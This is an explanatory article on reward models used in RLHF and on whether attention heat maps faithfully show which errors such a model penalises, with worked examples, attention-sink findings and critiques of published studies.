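# Whether attention weights in language-model reward models show which errors the model penalises

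## What a reward model computes, and what it means to explain a penalty

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train other language models, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of which responses are better and fit a reward model to these judgements. Finally, the language model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

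A reward model gives a score but no reasons for it. To find the reasons, people often make a heat map of the response, colouring its words according to the model's attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that record how strongly one position in the text draws on another. Whether a highlighted wrong date shows that the model lowered the score because of the date depends on how the network turns words into a score and on what one means by a penalty.

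### From text to score

The network splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) analysed Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available reward model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes through every layer of the model. Each layer adds to this vector, so its value after any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Two kinds of component make these additions.

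Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector at the position that receives information and a "key" vector at each position that might supply it. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (the sum of the products of their matching entries), scales the results, and applies the softmax function, which turns them into attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The head then uses these weights to take a weighted average of another set of vectors, the "values", and adds a transformed version of that average to the receiving position. Each layer has many heads that run in parallel. In the decoder models that serve as reward models, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last token has access to the whole text.

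The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works within one position at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an attention head that brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, where an MLP can then combine them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

An ordinary language model ends in a component that converts the last vector into probabilities for the next token. A reward model has a reward head there instead, a single linear layer:

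r = w·h + b

Here h is the last token's final hidden state (its residual stream after the top layer), w is a learned vector of the same length, and b is a constant. *CRISP* (2026), a typical case, adds a randomly initialised head of this form to two Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and then trains the head and the whole network beneath it together. The score has no upper or lower bound.

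### What the training labels contain

The usual training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a human or an AI judge preferred. Developers fit the model with a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response at sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training pushes down, is

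−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1.0, the sigmoid of 1.0 is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. If both scores rose by ten, the loss would stay at 0.31, because it depends only on the difference. As Lambert points out, a score therefore has no absolute zero, and a reward of 2.0 means very little on its own.

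The label applies to the whole response. If an annotator prefers one answer because the other has a wrong date, the dataset records the preference but not the reason. In other cases, the annotator may not have noticed the error at all. The two answers will also differ in length, wording, order and tone, and training can lower the loss by using any of these that correlates with being preferred. For each pair, the training signal is a single number, the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference (−0.27 in the example), which enters the network at the last token of each response and doesn't indicate where an error is.

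*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) shows that such training does little to constrain the outputs at earlier positions. Nikulkov trained reward models on seven base models in the standard way, then applied the reward head halfway through each response as well as at the end. The models picked the preferred response 84 to 94 per cent of the time from complete responses, but only 48 to 60 per cent of the time from first halves, where guessing gives 50. Having less evidence in half a response only partly explains the drop, because the largest model reached 89 per cent on first halves when Nikulkov added loss terms that tie the earlier outputs to the final score. He also scored a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. The standard model's output fluctuated from token to token with no clear change at the mistake, while the output of the model with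 the added terms fell sharply there and partly recovered afterwards.

Some reward models are trained on labels for specific parts of a response. For a process reward model, annotators mark each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, and training applies the loss at the end of each step. These labels show which steps are wrong, but not which words within them.

### The penalty for one error

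Since the labels do not fix what a model penalises, one has to measure it. The most direct way is to repair the error, leave everything else alone, and score the response again:

penalty = r(response with the error repaired) − r(response with the error)

Suppose an imaginary reward model scores responses to the prompt "When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon, and who was aboard?" One response is "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1968. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface while Michael Collins stayed in orbit." The landing was in 1969. If the model gives this response 3.1, and gives the same response 3.9 with the year corrected, the penalty for the wrong date is 0.8. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the model predicts a 69 per cent probability that a judge would prefer the corrected version. A penalty of zero would mean that the model scores both versions the same, and a negative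 penalty would mean that it scores the version with the mistake higher.

The constant b cancels in the subtraction, which leaves w·(h after repair − h before). Attention is a sensible place to look for the source of this difference because correcting the year changes the starting vector only at the year's position. Earlier positions are unaffected, and the last token is the same in both versions, so any difference in the last token's final vector must have come through attention heads. It could have come through heads in any layer and by way of other positions, but the usual heat map covers only the last layer or the last few.

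The repair has to change only the error. Swapping one digit does this, but rewriting a faulty argument will usually also alter its length and tone, which may affect the score. Raw penalties from different models are also not comparable. Across preference pairs about helpfulness, Nadaf found an average gap between the better and the worse response of 6.4 in the Skywork model and 0.08 in ArmoRM, another well-known reward model. A penalty of 0.8 would be an eighth of the average gap in Skywork but ten times that in ArmoRM.

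### Three questions in one heat map

Suppose the heat map for the Apollo answer shows "1968" in the darkest colour. A reader can draw three different conclusions: that attention falls on the error, that attention indicates what affects the score, and that the model lowers its score because the year is wrong.

Checking whether attention falls on the error tests how plausible the explanation is. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a plausible explanation as one that convinces people, and a faithful one as one that accurately reflects how the model reached its output. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the words an explanation highlights with the words human annotators highlighted. For a reward model, the annotators' words would naturally be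 the error span, the words that contain the mistake. A good match shows that the explanation is plausible, but it is not evidence of how the model produced the score. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should be kept out of any test of faithfulness, partly because an explanation must also work when the model is wrong. If a reward model's score does not depend on whether a date is right, a faithful explanation of the score will not pick out a wrong date, and it will look like a bad explanation to a person checking facts.

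Testing whether attention faithfully explains the score requires editing the text or the network. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others, which one can check by erasing the supposedly important parts and seeing whether the output changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to explanations in words. If an explanation names a behaviour that the reward model favours, adding that behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that response's score. When GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024, wrote the explanations, only 35 to 38 per cent passed both checks, depending on the reward model. Some of the failures may be due to the edits, since a rewrite seldom changes only one thing, but the low pass rate is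 a reason not to trust an explanation just because it reads well.

No test conclusively establishes whether an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, whose results can differ across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary across models and kinds of input. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights are faithful enough to be useful.

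Whether the model penalises the wrong year depends only on its scores, so the repair test can answer this without a heat map. The answers can differ in several ways, which this table illustrates with invented figures. Each row describes a different imaginary model scoring the Apollo answer.

| Darkest part of the map | What edits do to the score | Attention on the error? | Attention tracks the score? | Penalty for the error? |
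|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date | Replacing the date with "in the late 1960s" costs 1.0; correcting the year changes nothing; other edits hardly matter | Yes | Yes | No |
| The date | Correcting the year gains 0.3; deleting the sentence about the crew, which gets almost no attention, costs 2.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The sentence about the crew | Deleting that sentence costs 2.0; correcting the year changes nothing | No | Yes | No |
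| The final full stop | Correcting the year gains 0.8; deleting the full stop changes nothing | No | No | Yes |

The model in the top row is the most likely to mislead. Its map highlights the error, and the highlighted words do affect the score, but the model rewards any exact date, right or wrong. Someone who looked only at the map would think the model checks facts. The model in the bottom row does penalise the mistake, but its map doesn't show this, perhaps because earlier layers had already moved the information away from the date.

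Published work sometimes infers the reason for a model's decision directly from a map. *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) compares two reward models on a customer's complaint about a late parcel. Only one model ranked the helpful reply above the dismissive one. In its map, strongly negative values (on a scale from −1 to 1) linked conflicting words, such as "expedited" in one reply and "wait" in the other, and Zang calls this the key to the correct decision. But a standard reward model scores the two replies in separate passes, as Zang stresses, so a link between those words cannot have contributed to either score. The map may still reflect something real about how the two models represent the words, but a single example with no edits to the text cannot show that this was the reason for the ranking.

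### Why auditors and developers need the answer

Auditors want to know what a reward model will reward before anyone optimises against it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Bias After Another* that developers also use reward models to pick the best of several responses, filter training data and automate the search for harmful outputs, so these audits have a wide audience. They tested five reward models, most of them at or near the state of the art. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it came without a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure", and adding a hedge to correct answers cut accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. Preferences can also come from outside the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in values between reward models to the Llama and Gemma models on which developers built them. An auditor who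 sees attention on a wrong date and approves the model as sensitive to factual errors may be approving one that responds mainly to confident phrasing.

Knowing which words lowered a response's score can help developers train a language model. Common training methods derive one coefficient from that score and apply it to every token, so they penalise the correct words along with the error. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query with one wrong column, where training with several combined rewards reinforced the entire query, including the mistake. Penalising the column itself would be better, and attention weights might locate it with little extra computation, since the network already produces them. But if the highest weights fall on the wrong words, training will discourage correct text and leave the error unpenalised.

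## How attention in the last layers enters the score

Dividing a score among words by their attention weights makes sense only if words with more weight have more effect on the score. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) assume this in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where they use a reward model's attention to train another model. They treat the last layer as the most relevant to the prediction, average its weights over the heads, and give each token a share of the reward proportional to its average weight. One can check the assumption by writing out how the weights enter the score.

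### Which weights can matter

In each attention head, the weights form a triangular grid. Row t contains the weights that position t gives to positions 1 to t. After the last layer's attention, no component moves information between positions, and the reward head reads only the last position. Therefore, only the bottom row of each grid in the last layer can affect the score. For a text of 500 tokens, each head in that layer computes 125,250 weights, but only the 500 in the bottom row can affect the score. A heat map of this layer that averages over all the rows mostly shows weights that have no effect.

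In the layers below the last, every row of attention weights can affect the score, because the last layer draws on the vectors at all positions. A map that averages the last token's row over the last few layers leaves out the other rows.

### From a weight to a contribution

Let h_i be the vector at position i that enters the last layer's attention after normalisation rescales it, and let α_i be one head's attention weight from the last token to position i. The head multiplies each h_i by a learned matrix, W_V, to get a value vector. It then averages the value vectors using the weights α_i, multiplies the result by a second learned matrix, W_O, and adds it to the last token's residual stream.

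For given weights, these steps and the reward head's dot product with w are all multiplication and addition, so one can apply W_O and w to each position separately and add up at the end. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote attention in this way, as a weighted sum of transformed vectors, and showed that the same works for many heads at once. Taking the dot product with w gives the direct contribution of position i to the score:

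c_i = sum over heads of α_i × w·(W_O W_V h_i)

The second factor, called the projection here, is how much the head would shift the score if it gave position i all its weight. A heat map shows only the first factor.

Leaving aside the final normalisation, the whole score is then

r = w·(the last token's vector before the layer) + sum of all c_i + w·(MLP output) + b

The first term contains everything earlier layers wrote into the last token's vector, and the last layer's attention weights contain no information about it. This term can be large. By Nadaf's measure, half of the gap between the better and the worse response in the Skywork reward model was in place about nine-tenths of the way up the layers.

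The final normalisation makes comparisons between texts harder. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations for the Llama family of models, which divide the last vector by its length just before the output layer and multiply it by a constant. Within one response, this rescales every contribution by the same factor, so their signs and ranking stay the same. But the vector's length depends on the whole text. If correcting an error makes the vector 10 per cent longer, every contribution shrinks by about 9 per cent, including those from unchanged words.

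The MLP in the last layer takes as input the last token's vector after attention has added to it. In Llama models, the MLP computes two functions of that vector and multiplies them, so its output can contain products of information from different positions. For example, the effect of a date may depend on what attention brought in from the question. Such a product can't be divided among tokens in a unique way, so c_i is only the direct contribution.

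### An invented example

An imaginary reward model with a single attention head scores the response "Armstrong and Aldrin walked on the Moon in 1968". All the figures are invented. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat the correct clause and the wrong date as one token each, and we ignore the MLP, the normalisation and what earlier layers added. A special start token comes before the text, and an end token comes after it, in the last position. The table omits the end token's attention weight on itself because it is close to zero.

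| Source | Weight | Projection | Contribution | Projection after repair | Contribution after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct clause | 0.30 | +1.0 | +0.30 | +1.0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong date | 0.10 | −6.0 | −0.60 | +2.0 | +0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | | −0.30 | | +0.50 |

The date accounts for the whole reduction in the score because its projection is strongly negative. On an attention heat map, however, the date would be fainter than the clause, and the start token would be the darkest.

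If "1969" replaces "1968" and the weights stay as they are, the total rises from −0.30 to +0.50, so the penalty for the error is 0.80. The heat map does not change. The penalty is larger than the date's contribution of −0.60 because the correct year also adds to the reward. If the date were deleted instead, the softmax would redistribute its weight among the remaining tokens, the clause's contribution would rise from 0.30 to 0.33, and the total would rise by 0.63. A word's effect therefore depends on what it is compared with. In a real model, correcting the year would also change the key at that position, so the weights would shift too.

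### Signs, sizes and averages

Softmax weights are never negative, but a projection can have either sign. A map of the weights therefore doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the score, so the map alone can't show what the model penalises.

Projections also vary in size, partly because the transformed vectors W_O W_V h_i differ in length. Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22 per cent around the average, and in the most variable head the longest was thirteen times the shortest. Common words contributed less because their vectors were shorter, not because their attention weights were lower. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency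 (0.06).

Even a long vector adds nothing directly to the score if it is at right angles to w. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. The vectors in a trained model aren't random, but a position can still add a long vector to the last token's vector without changing the score much.

Averaging over heads loses more information. If two heads each give the date a weight of 0.5, with projections of +2 and −2, the date looks important on the averaged map but contributes nothing to the score. Conversely, if only one of 32 heads attends to the date, with a weight of 0.64 and a projection of −6, the date's average weight is only 0.02, but it lowers the score by 3.84.

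### Attention sinks

Large weights on the start token, such as 0.60, are normal. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token receives the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads in Llama and other widely used models. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information.

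The most common explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to add. Training then leads the head to put that weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to the output.

Sun and colleagues traced how the first token comes to play this role. It can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same simple transformation to it in every text. An early MLP then makes a few entries of its vector very large, and normalisation turns the result into a nearly constant vector. Many heads learn queries that match its key. In the seven Llama and Qwen models they tested, over 98 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary developed these large entries when placed first, but rarely did so at later positions. Full stops and newlines can also develop them at later positions, because in early layers they attend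 mostly to themselves.

The meaning of the text has little effect on whether a head has an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average share of attention was above 0.3. With inputs of 64 tokens, 99 per cent of the heads in Llama 3 8B met this test on ordinary text, and 91 per cent did on random tokens. The chat version had almost the same share as the base model. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, so only about ten lacked a sink on ordinary text, and most of the 32 heads in the last layer must have had one. Skywork and ArmoRM are both built on models from the Llama 3 family.

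A sink can still affect the score. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the sink's value vector as zero and shows that the head's output then equals what it would be without the sink, multiplied by one minus the sink's weight. In the invented example, raising the sink's weight from 0.60 to 0.80 would halve the total from −0.30 to −0.15. Leaving the start token off the map and rescaling the rest discards this information. In practice, the value vector is not quite zero. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from five models at the last position of the text, whose row is the one that matters here. The sink's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head and pointed slightly away from them.

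Other papers propose different purposes for sinks. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks stop a model from mixing too much information between positions. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the idea of a sink as an empty position with that of a staging area, where the model stores information to use later. A sink in the middle of the text could be a staging area for the response, but the start token cannot, because it comes first and receives nothing from later tokens.

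Secondary attention sinks are easier to misread than the start token. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found them in Qwen models and some related models, but did not find them in Llama 3.1. Uninformative tokens at any position behaved normally in the early layers, became sinks in the middle layers, and remained sinks for between 2 and 22 layers. In a reward model with a Qwen base, a token that receives high attention halfway through a response may be a sink of this kind.

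Some newer designs weaken sinks without making the weights a better guide to the score. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test that gave each head an extra learned slot for surplus attention, but in several heads the first token still received a lot. Gates work better. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number that depends on the input, so the head can add nothing without needing a sink. Sun and colleagues found that using a separate gate for each head eliminated sinks with little loss of performance. But the attention weights don't include the gate's value, so the contribution formula needs an extra factor that a heat map leaves out. In Kimi K3, a recent model, only 24 of the 93 layers use gated attention over the whole text. The other 69 carry forward a fixed-size summary and have no softmax weights to show in a heat map.

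### How a full stop can carry the error

By the last layer, h_i also holds information from earlier words, because each position has been through many rounds of attention. So far, we have read the formula as if h_i represented only word i.

Punctuation is the best-studied case. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that language models gather a phrase's positive or negative sentiment at the comma or full stop that follows it. The experimenters kept the attention weights fixed and swapped the value vectors at different positions. When the full stop came right after the opinion phrase, swapping the vectors at the full stop had 0.29 times as much effect as swapping those at the phrase. With 22 irrelevant tokens in between, it had 1.15 times as much effect.

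Reliance on punctuation varies between models. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in the later layers of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the model could still answer questions when the experimenters set every position to zero except the full stops and question marks. When they set only the punctuation to zero, performance collapsed. In a Gemma model, punctuation was sufficient in a few layers, but it was not both sufficient and necessary in any layer.

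Positions can also keep the meaning of their own token. In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 models maths problems along with worked examples. In one case, a model used the number 160 from an example in its answer to a different problem. The position of "160" had received little information from other tokens before it influenced the output, so it still roughly represented that number.

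A high weight on a full stop is therefore hard to interpret. The full stop may be a sink with a tiny value vector, or it may carry a summary of the sentence, including the wrong year. The projection may differ greatly between these two cases even when the weight is the same.

Because of mixing, correcting a date can change the vectors at every later position as well as at the date. The penalty can therefore reach the last layer through any of these later positions, and the contribution formula may give a value close to zero for the date's own position even if the model penalises the wrong date heavily.

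### Proposed corrections

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed norm-weighted attention, which replaces each attention weight with the length of the weighted vector α_i × W_O W_V h_i. For a whole layer, they add up these vectors over the heads before measuring the length, so opposing contributions from different heads cancel out. This method also largely removes sinks. In BERT, the separator token and punctuation had very large weights but generally small norm-weighted values. When the researchers matched words in a German-to-English translation system using norm-weighted values instead of raw weights, the error rate in the best layer fell from 29.8 to 25.0 per cent. That test compares the matches with a reference set, so it measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

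A vector's length, however, has no sign and does not depend on the direction of w. For a reward model, an easy improvement is to take the dot product of the summed vector with w, which gives c_i itself. Neither measure traces information back to the words it came from.

Attention rollout addresses this last problem. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average each layer's weights over the heads and mix them half and half with an identity matrix, which stands for the part of each vector that passes straight through:

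A = 0.5 × (attention weights) + 0.5 × I

They then multiply the matrices of all the layers together. Suppose the last token gives a full stop a weight of 0.8, and in the layer below, the full stop gives the date a weight of 0.6. Once both weights are halved, this path adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the date's weight, even if the last token gives the date no weight directly.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the prediction. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 with rollout. On a sentiment model, they compared both methods with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. They also warn that rollout favours early tokens in decoders, which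 most current reward models are. Rollout ignores value vectors and MLPs, and it assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection rather than measuring it.

A more basic limitation of raw weights, norm-weighted attention and rollout is that all three omit w. Reversing the sign of w would turn every penalty into a bonus but leave the maps unchanged. ArmoRM comes close to a real case of this because it computes 19 quality scores from the same network, so one attention map would have to explain all 19.

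Multiplying an attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the weight increases, accounts for the weight's effect on the score. In the last layer, without the MLP and the final normalisation, the gradient is exactly w·(W_O W_V h_i), so multiplying it by the weight and summing over heads gives the contribution formula. With the MLP and normalisation present, the gradient also depends on their local slopes.

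However, published versions often drop the sign. Yan and colleagues add up the products over heads and take the absolute value. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), Chefer, Gur and Wolf multiply the gradient by a relevance score passed back from the output, keep only the positive values, and combine the layers much as rollout does. They designed this method to show what supports a given class. Applied to a reward, it would leave out the words that lower the score, unless one applied it to the negative of the score instead.

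The next table applies these methods to the invented example. The norm-weighted attention values use assumed lengths of 0, 5 and 8 for the transformed vectors and 1 for w. The positive-only row uses attention weights in place of Chefer and colleagues' relevance scores. Rollout gives the end token 0.50 because the identity matrix assigns half of the total to the last position itself.

| Method | Start token | Correct clause | Wrong date | End token |
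|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Rollout over this one layer | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Attention × gradient, with sign | 0 | +0.30 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Attention × gradient, absolute value | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Attention × gradient, positive only | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Only the signed product identifies the date as the source of the reduction. But it describes a small change in one weight with everything else fixed, whereas correcting an error also changes keys and values. The product for the date is −0.60, while correcting the date raises the score by 0.80. The other 0.20 is what "1969" adds to the score, and finding it requires a second run with the corrected text.

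## Where trained reward models direct their attention

In a trained reward model, most attention goes to tokens that carry none of the text. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as a reward model on the 161,000 training pairs of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people compared chatbot responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then measured how the model divided its attention among the start token, the context (the user's latest message and any earlier turns), an end marker and the response. Their formula uses the final token's query.

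The published figures for HH-RLHF stop at layer 28 of 32. Figures for the last four layers come from RMB, a benchmark of preference pairs that the model had not trained on. The table combines the figures for the five context segments, which Dou and colleagues list separately. Some rows do not sum to exactly 1 because of rounding.

| Data and layers | Start token | Context | End marker | Response |
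|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, layers 1–4 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| HH-RLHF, layers 5–8 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| HH-RLHF, layers 25–28 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| RMB, layers 25–28 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| RMB, layers 29–32 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

The two special tokens together receive between 60 and 89 per cent of the attention, as one would expect from attention sinks. In the last four layers, the whole response receives 11 per cent. In a 200-token response, the average token would then get a weight of about 0.0006. A wrong date of five tokens would get less than 3 per cent of the attention even if each token got ten times the average. A heat map of the response alone, rescaled so that its highest weight looks dark, therefore shows how the model divides that 11 per cent.

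The attention shares alone don't support Dou and colleagues' conclusion that the model neglects the context and relies on the response. With the special tokens left out, the context receives about as much attention as the response, or more, in nearly every group of layers, and in the last four layers the response has the smallest share of all. The shares are also totals, so they depend on how long each part is.

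In the published grid, the end marker stands between the context and the response, so it presumably closes the context. Unlike the start token, it comes after everything the user wrote, so the 32 per cent of attention it receives may be either surplus attention or the main way the user's question affects the score.

### Removing and rewriting the context

Changing the context and comparing the scores gives better evidence that the model makes little use of it. Dou and colleagues deleted more and more of the context, starting from the beginning, and measured how often the model still preferred the response that people had preferred. Accuracy was 72.0 per cent with the full context, 71.9 per cent with half of it removed and 68.5 per cent with nine-tenths removed.

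When the researchers asked GPT-4o which parts of the context were relevant to judging the responses, it mostly picked parts near the end, so deleting from the front removes the least useful text first. Raising the deleted share from 90 to 97 per cent reduced accuracy from 68.5 to 61.8 per cent, almost twice the drop caused by deleting the first 90 per cent. The model seems to make little use of earlier turns but considerable use of the last few words before the response. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, so the model keeps more than half of its advantage over guessing even with almost no context.

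In a test similar to the repair test, the researchers also changed what the user wanted in two conversations and left the responses unchanged. In one conversation, a user who plans to adopt a plant-based diet asks for tips, and the response recommends preparing meals in advance and eating a variety of whole foods. This response scored 3.06. In the rewritten version, the user asks how else to reduce their environmental impact. The same response no longer answers the question, but its score fell only to 2.91.

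The other conversation is less convincing. A user asks for laptops "suitable for everyday office work", and the response, a list of gaming laptops, scored 1.52. When the researchers changed the request to "a few more laptops", the score rose to 2.36. They regard this as a mistake because the user had said in earlier turns that the laptop was for work and browsing. But the rise also shows that the model reacts to the user's last message, since gaming laptops are a worse answer to the first request than to the second.

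A larger test used RPR, a dataset in which changing the scenario reverses which of two responses is better. The reward model failed to reverse its preference in 81 per cent of cases. This result does not depend on attention weights, and it is the paper's strongest evidence that the model often fails to account for what makes a response suitable.

### Attention in correct and incorrect judgements

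If attention explained the scores, we might expect it to differ between the pairs a model judges correctly and those it gets wrong. Dou and colleagues compared the two groups on RMB, dividing each context into ten equal segments. They report that the model attends more to the context when it judges correctly.

The figures show how the model divides its attention within the context, not how much attention the context receives in total, because the ten shares in each row add up to about 1 in both groups. In layers 21 to 24, the sixth segment received 19 per cent of the context's attention in correct cases and 9 per cent in incorrect ones, but the last segment, where relevant text is most common, received almost the same share in both (19 and 18 per cent).

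Zang also trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, but looked at attention across the whole sequence. He divided each prompt and response into ten stages of equal length and averaged the attention at each stage. Attention grew fairly steadily in sequences that the model classified correctly, but rose abruptly in the later stages of those it misclassified. Zang concludes that good decisions come from attending to the relationship between prompt and response, and bad ones from focusing too much on the end.

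Differences in length could produce the same pattern. Zang's input format, like Dou and colleagues', has an end marker between the prompt and the response, and in Dou and colleagues' model that marker received about a third of all attention. If Zang's averages include the marker, whichever stage contains it will show a jump. The marker falls about four-fifths of the way through when the prompt has 400 tokens and the response has 100, but in the middle when each has 250. Late spikes might therefore mean only that the misclassified sequences had shorter responses relative to their prompts. Even if the averages exclude the marker, misjudged pairs may be harder to judge, with two responses of nearly equal quality or a label that many people would dispute. A fair comparison would match correct and incorrect cases on length, topic and how strongly annotators agreed.

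Zang attributes the pattern to the one-way attention of decoder models, which he says keeps a reward model from interacting with preceding tokens. But one-way attention prevents a token from attending to later tokens, not earlier ones. In Dou and colleagues' measurements, the first token receives the largest share of attention.

Zang also masked the sequences from front to back. Accuracy stayed stable at first and dropped sharply after about 80 per cent of the text was masked. Because he masked the response as well as the prompt, this suggests that the end of a response is often enough to pick the preferred one. But the model may have been using the length of the remaining text rather than its content. If the masking removes the same percentage of each text, the longer response still has more text left, and length alone can predict preferences to some extent.

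The customer-service example from the first section is the closest either paper comes to showing attention on particular faults. Besides "expedited" and "wait", the successful model's map strongly separated "apologize" in the helpful reply from "beyond" and "control" in the dismissive one, which calls logistics problems "beyond our control". The unsuccessful model's map showed no marked differences between words. Some of the plotted values are negative, so they can't be plain attention weights. Zang's training method computes simulated attention between two responses by multiplying the queries of one by the keys of the other, and the map may show a rescaled version of the result. The two models will also differ internally in many other ways, any of which could explain why only one ranked the replies correctly.

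### Training a model to attend differently

Both papers go on to change the attention and measure whether the reward model improves. Dou and colleagues' method, AttnRM, adds two terms to the usual loss:

loss = usual loss − (β/2)(Z_chosen + Z_rejected) + (γ/2)(J_chosen + J_rejected)

Z is the average attention score of the relevant context tokens across all layers, and J measures how unevenly the model spreads attention among those tokens. Training therefore rewards the model for attending to relevant context and penalises it for concentrating that attention on a few tokens. The researchers set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.2. To find the relevant tokens, they split each long context into ten segments and asked another language model whether each segment was key to judging the responses. Their formula for the attention score uses the scaled dot product of query and key, before the softmax.

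The training changed attention much more than accuracy. On RMB, the context's share of attention in the last four layers rose from 14 to 38 per cent, while the start token's fell from 43 to 27 per cent. Accuracy rose from 56.2 to 58.1 per cent on RMB's helpfulness pairs, from 66.7 to 68.3 per cent on its harmlessness pairs, and by around 2 points on two other datasets. In the rewritten diet conversation, the AttnRM model's score for the unsuitable response fell from 2.89 to 1.57, a much larger drop than the standard model's.

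Dou and colleagues also used the reward models to train chatbots and had GPT-4o compare the results. On summarisation, the chatbot trained with AttnRM won 62 per cent of comparisons with the one trained on the standard reward model and lost 29 per cent. Its advantage was smaller in ordinary dialogue, where it won 38 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness, lost 22 per cent and tied the rest.

These gains don't show that low attention to the context caused the standard model's mistakes. The added terms alter the whole network during training, including its values, its MLPs and its reward head, and any of these changes could account for the improvement. The researchers also tried encouraging attention to the entire context instead of just the relevant segments. The resulting chatbot won 62.8 per cent of decided comparisons on prompts from unfamiliar datasets, against 65.1 per cent when GPT-4o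 chose the relevant segments. Most of the gain on those prompts therefore did not depend on directing attention to the relevant segments. On prompts from the training domain the gap was wider, 57.5 against 63.8 per cent, but with only 100 prompts sampled and many ties, it could be due to chance.

Zang's method, Interaction Distillation, is even harder to read as evidence about the original weights. It uses a second network as a teacher. This is DeBERTa, a smaller language model that reads text in both directions, which Zang first trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The teacher reads the chosen and rejected sequences together, so its attention can link words across the two. Zang then uses the reward model's queries and keys to compute the attention weights it would produce if it could also read both sequences together, and adds a loss that pulls these simulated weights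 towards the teacher's.

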